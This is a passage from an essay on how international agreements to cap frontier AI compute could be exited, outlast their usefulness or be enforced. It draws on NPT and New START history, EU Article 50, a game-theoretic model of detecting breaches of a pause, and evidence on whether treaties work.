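A government that loses such a vote may want to leave. Under the Vienna Convention, it can leave as the treaty provides or with every other party's consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, they had consented because of the old circumstances, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members' AI might qualify. But it would be hard to argue that the parties did not foresee this danger if their negotiators had discussed it.

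Most arms treaties have an exit clause. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. No one else has to agree that the events were serious enough, but the party must explain them and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many governments never accepted the withdrawal, and the United States still counts North Korea as violating the treaty. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal,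 and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

North Korea had built its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon before it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Article X of the treaty did not require it to give them up. The two full AI drafts would make a departing member wait a year and lose its large chip clusters. That rule is better on paper, but someone would still have to enforce it by collecting the chips.

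### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. It ran for ten years from 2011 and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension in February 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty two years later. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own data in response, though both governments promised to respect the limits. An American report on 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of the year, but the United States could not be sure without inspections.

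In September 2025 the Russian government offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the next day Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Russia then said it would respect the old limits if the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). On 17 February another American official denied that there was any "gentlemen's agreement" to respect them, RFE/RL reported. The United States wanted a new treaty instead (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

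The treaty expired at a time when the two governments could not agree on a successor, so neither had to withdraw. It had also become less attractive to the United States as China, which the treaty did not cover, built more warheads. A compute agreement between Washington and Beijing could lose its value in the same way if a third country built enough large data centres.

### Leaving a constitution

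In *Texas v. White* (1869), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could leave the Union only by revolution or with the other states' consent. Texas had sued to recover government bonds that its Confederate government sold during the Civil War, and the Court could hear the case only if Texas was still a state. It held that Texas had never stopped being one, because the Constitution created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". The Court drew partly on the Articles of Confederation, which had already called the Union perpetual. An agreement among states can therefore include a promise never to leave as easily as a constitution can.

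EU law has direct effect and supremacy, but member states can leave. Under Article 50 of the EU's main treaty, a state notifies the others, and its membership ends two years later unless they agree on another date. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after three extensions. Before it left, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the country could cancel its notice without the other members' permission. Some national constitutions also permit exit. Nevis may leave its federation with St Kitts if two-thirds of its voters agree, but a 1998 referendum fell short, with about 62 per cent in favour.

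An AI constitution could forbid exit, but it would be hard to enforce. The Union used its army to stop the South from leaving, and no AI body would have an army that could do the same to the United States or China. A ban would at most make their departure unlawful, and it would make both governments much less likely to join. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union seems a more useful model because it gives the remaining members time to prepare.

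### Planning the end of an AI agreement

Most drafters give more thought to starting an AI agreement than to ending it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, examines eight earlier cases and finds that none set out a test for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. (It gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X says three.)

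| Agreement | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years; the treaty then ended for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, later made unlimited | Three months, for extraordinary events | North Korea left; others dispute its exit |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, for extraordinary events | Nobody left, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
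| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, for extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol, 1985 and 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after four years | Nobody left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months, for extraordinary events | It expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after three years | The United States left twice |
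| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months, but no exit during a war | Nobody left |

The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used in a training run, and compares ways of deciding when to raise the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks. A period without accidents would be weak evidence of safety, since the cap would have kept the most dangerous models from being built. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose.

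The paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a large data centre. The paper recommends omitting the exit clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

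The arrangement is weakest at the end of the fifth year, when a government that wanted to resume training could apparently reject both the conditions and the extension, and the cap would lapse. If the cap instead continued until the parties agreed to raise it, a government that wanted to keep it would have the stronger position. Negotiators would have to choose between these risks.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

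An agreement can weaken over time even if no party leaves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals. One test case is a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would stop frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, so it doubles every year. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. There is less to pick up as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to draw level. In a simplified version with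 constant research speed, the catch-up time is

T = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a)

where G is the gap in ability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding chips, which they still need to serve customers. The gap *G* stays the same, but a follower that broke the agreement would have more compute, so *a* would be higher and the catch-up time *T* shorter. In the full model, *T* falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The leader therefore has less time to discover a breach and respond, even though its visible lead has not changed.

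Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. Each gets a value of 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from a secret breach that succeeds, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. If the leader discovers a breach in time, it restarts its own programme, because a race is worth more to it than waiting. A cheat who is caught therefore gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches p, where

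p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5, so p ≈ 32 per cent

If inspectors would find a breach at an average rate of m per month, and the leader has w months to respond, this requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. The window must therefore be at least

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months

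Catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9. After that date, enough monitoring to deter a breach would cost more than the agreement is worth to either government.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
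| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps by reducing the remaining risk of catastrophe from a three-year pause, by 32 per cent in the simulation. Gan applies the same cut to the game's assumed 10 per cent risk, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. The governments then have less reason to cheat and would pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the necessary window to about 3.4 months. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8, when so little of the three-year pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up.

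These dates show how the parts of the problem fit together, but they are not forecasts, because Gan chose the governments' values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. If the game uses the simulation's much higher risk of catastrophe from a race, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting, so its threat to restart is not credible. Cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although the leader in the simulation would still reach the final stage first after restarting. Deterrence does not guarantee safety either, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

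The main result, which needs fewer assumptions, is that a fixed deadline for detecting breaches eventually allows too much time if the number of chips keeps growing. In Gan's example, a standard that allows ten months for detection works at the start but fails after a year, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Negotiators could write a schedule of stricter deadlines into the treaty, as they did for CFCs, so that no later vote was needed. They could also limit the growth in chips, but this would burden everyone who uses chips for ordinary work.

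Delay also matters when choosing voting rules. If a council took two months to confirm a breach and release the other side from the pause, the agreement would lose eight of its nineteen months.

### Retaliation after a breach

Deterrence in Gan's model depends on the leader's freedom to retaliate, which treaty law generally provides. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, any innocent party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a secret training run would probably qualify as such a breach of a pause agreement.

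Members of a constitution-like order normally cannot justify breaking its rules by pointing to someone else's breach. In 1964 the European Court of Justice told Belgium and Luxembourg that the Community's failure to act did not excuse their unlawful charges on dairy imports. The Court and the Commission enforce the rules instead. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an order about its judges, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

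Withholding money works against Poland because Poland receives more from the EU than it pays in. An AI body would have nothing comparable to withhold from the United States or China. If its constitution also forbade them to respond to each other's breaches, it would remove the main deterrent without replacing it.

### Does a binding text improve compliance?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest review of the evidence, and its findings are discouraging. The researchers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for every quantitative study of a treaty's effects and found 224, according to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on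 security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

The team also compared four ways of holding governments to their promises: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that it had planned the enforcement test before it saw the results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

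An inspectorate that only published its findings would be a form of oversight and transparency, so this counts against the most modest proposals. It is consistent with Gan's model, in which monitoring deters only if the other government can act on a finding.

The review is a weaker guide to arms control than its title suggests. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out New START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most other agreements between Washington and Moscow. It reports results as Z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect differs from chance but not how large it is. Averages can also hide exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which most specialists consider a success. The review does not compare treaties with constitutions or informal promises. The studies it reviewed found larger effects around signing than after a treaty entered into force,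 which suggests that persuasion during the negotiations may matter more than the legal duty.

No published rebuttal seems to have appeared, but lawyers and political scientists had argued about the underlying problem for decades. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that governments keep most of their treaty promises, and that breaches usually come from unclear texts or a lack of means to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that governments comply so well because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They argued that deeper commitments need enforcement. A compute limit that stopped a profitable training run would be such a commitment.

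Governments sometimes make large concessions without a binding agreement. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev announced, one after the other, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and most of the withdrawals took place. Neither side had a right to inspect the other, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. A treaty could have given the Americans a right to check, though it might not have made Russia more willing to comply.
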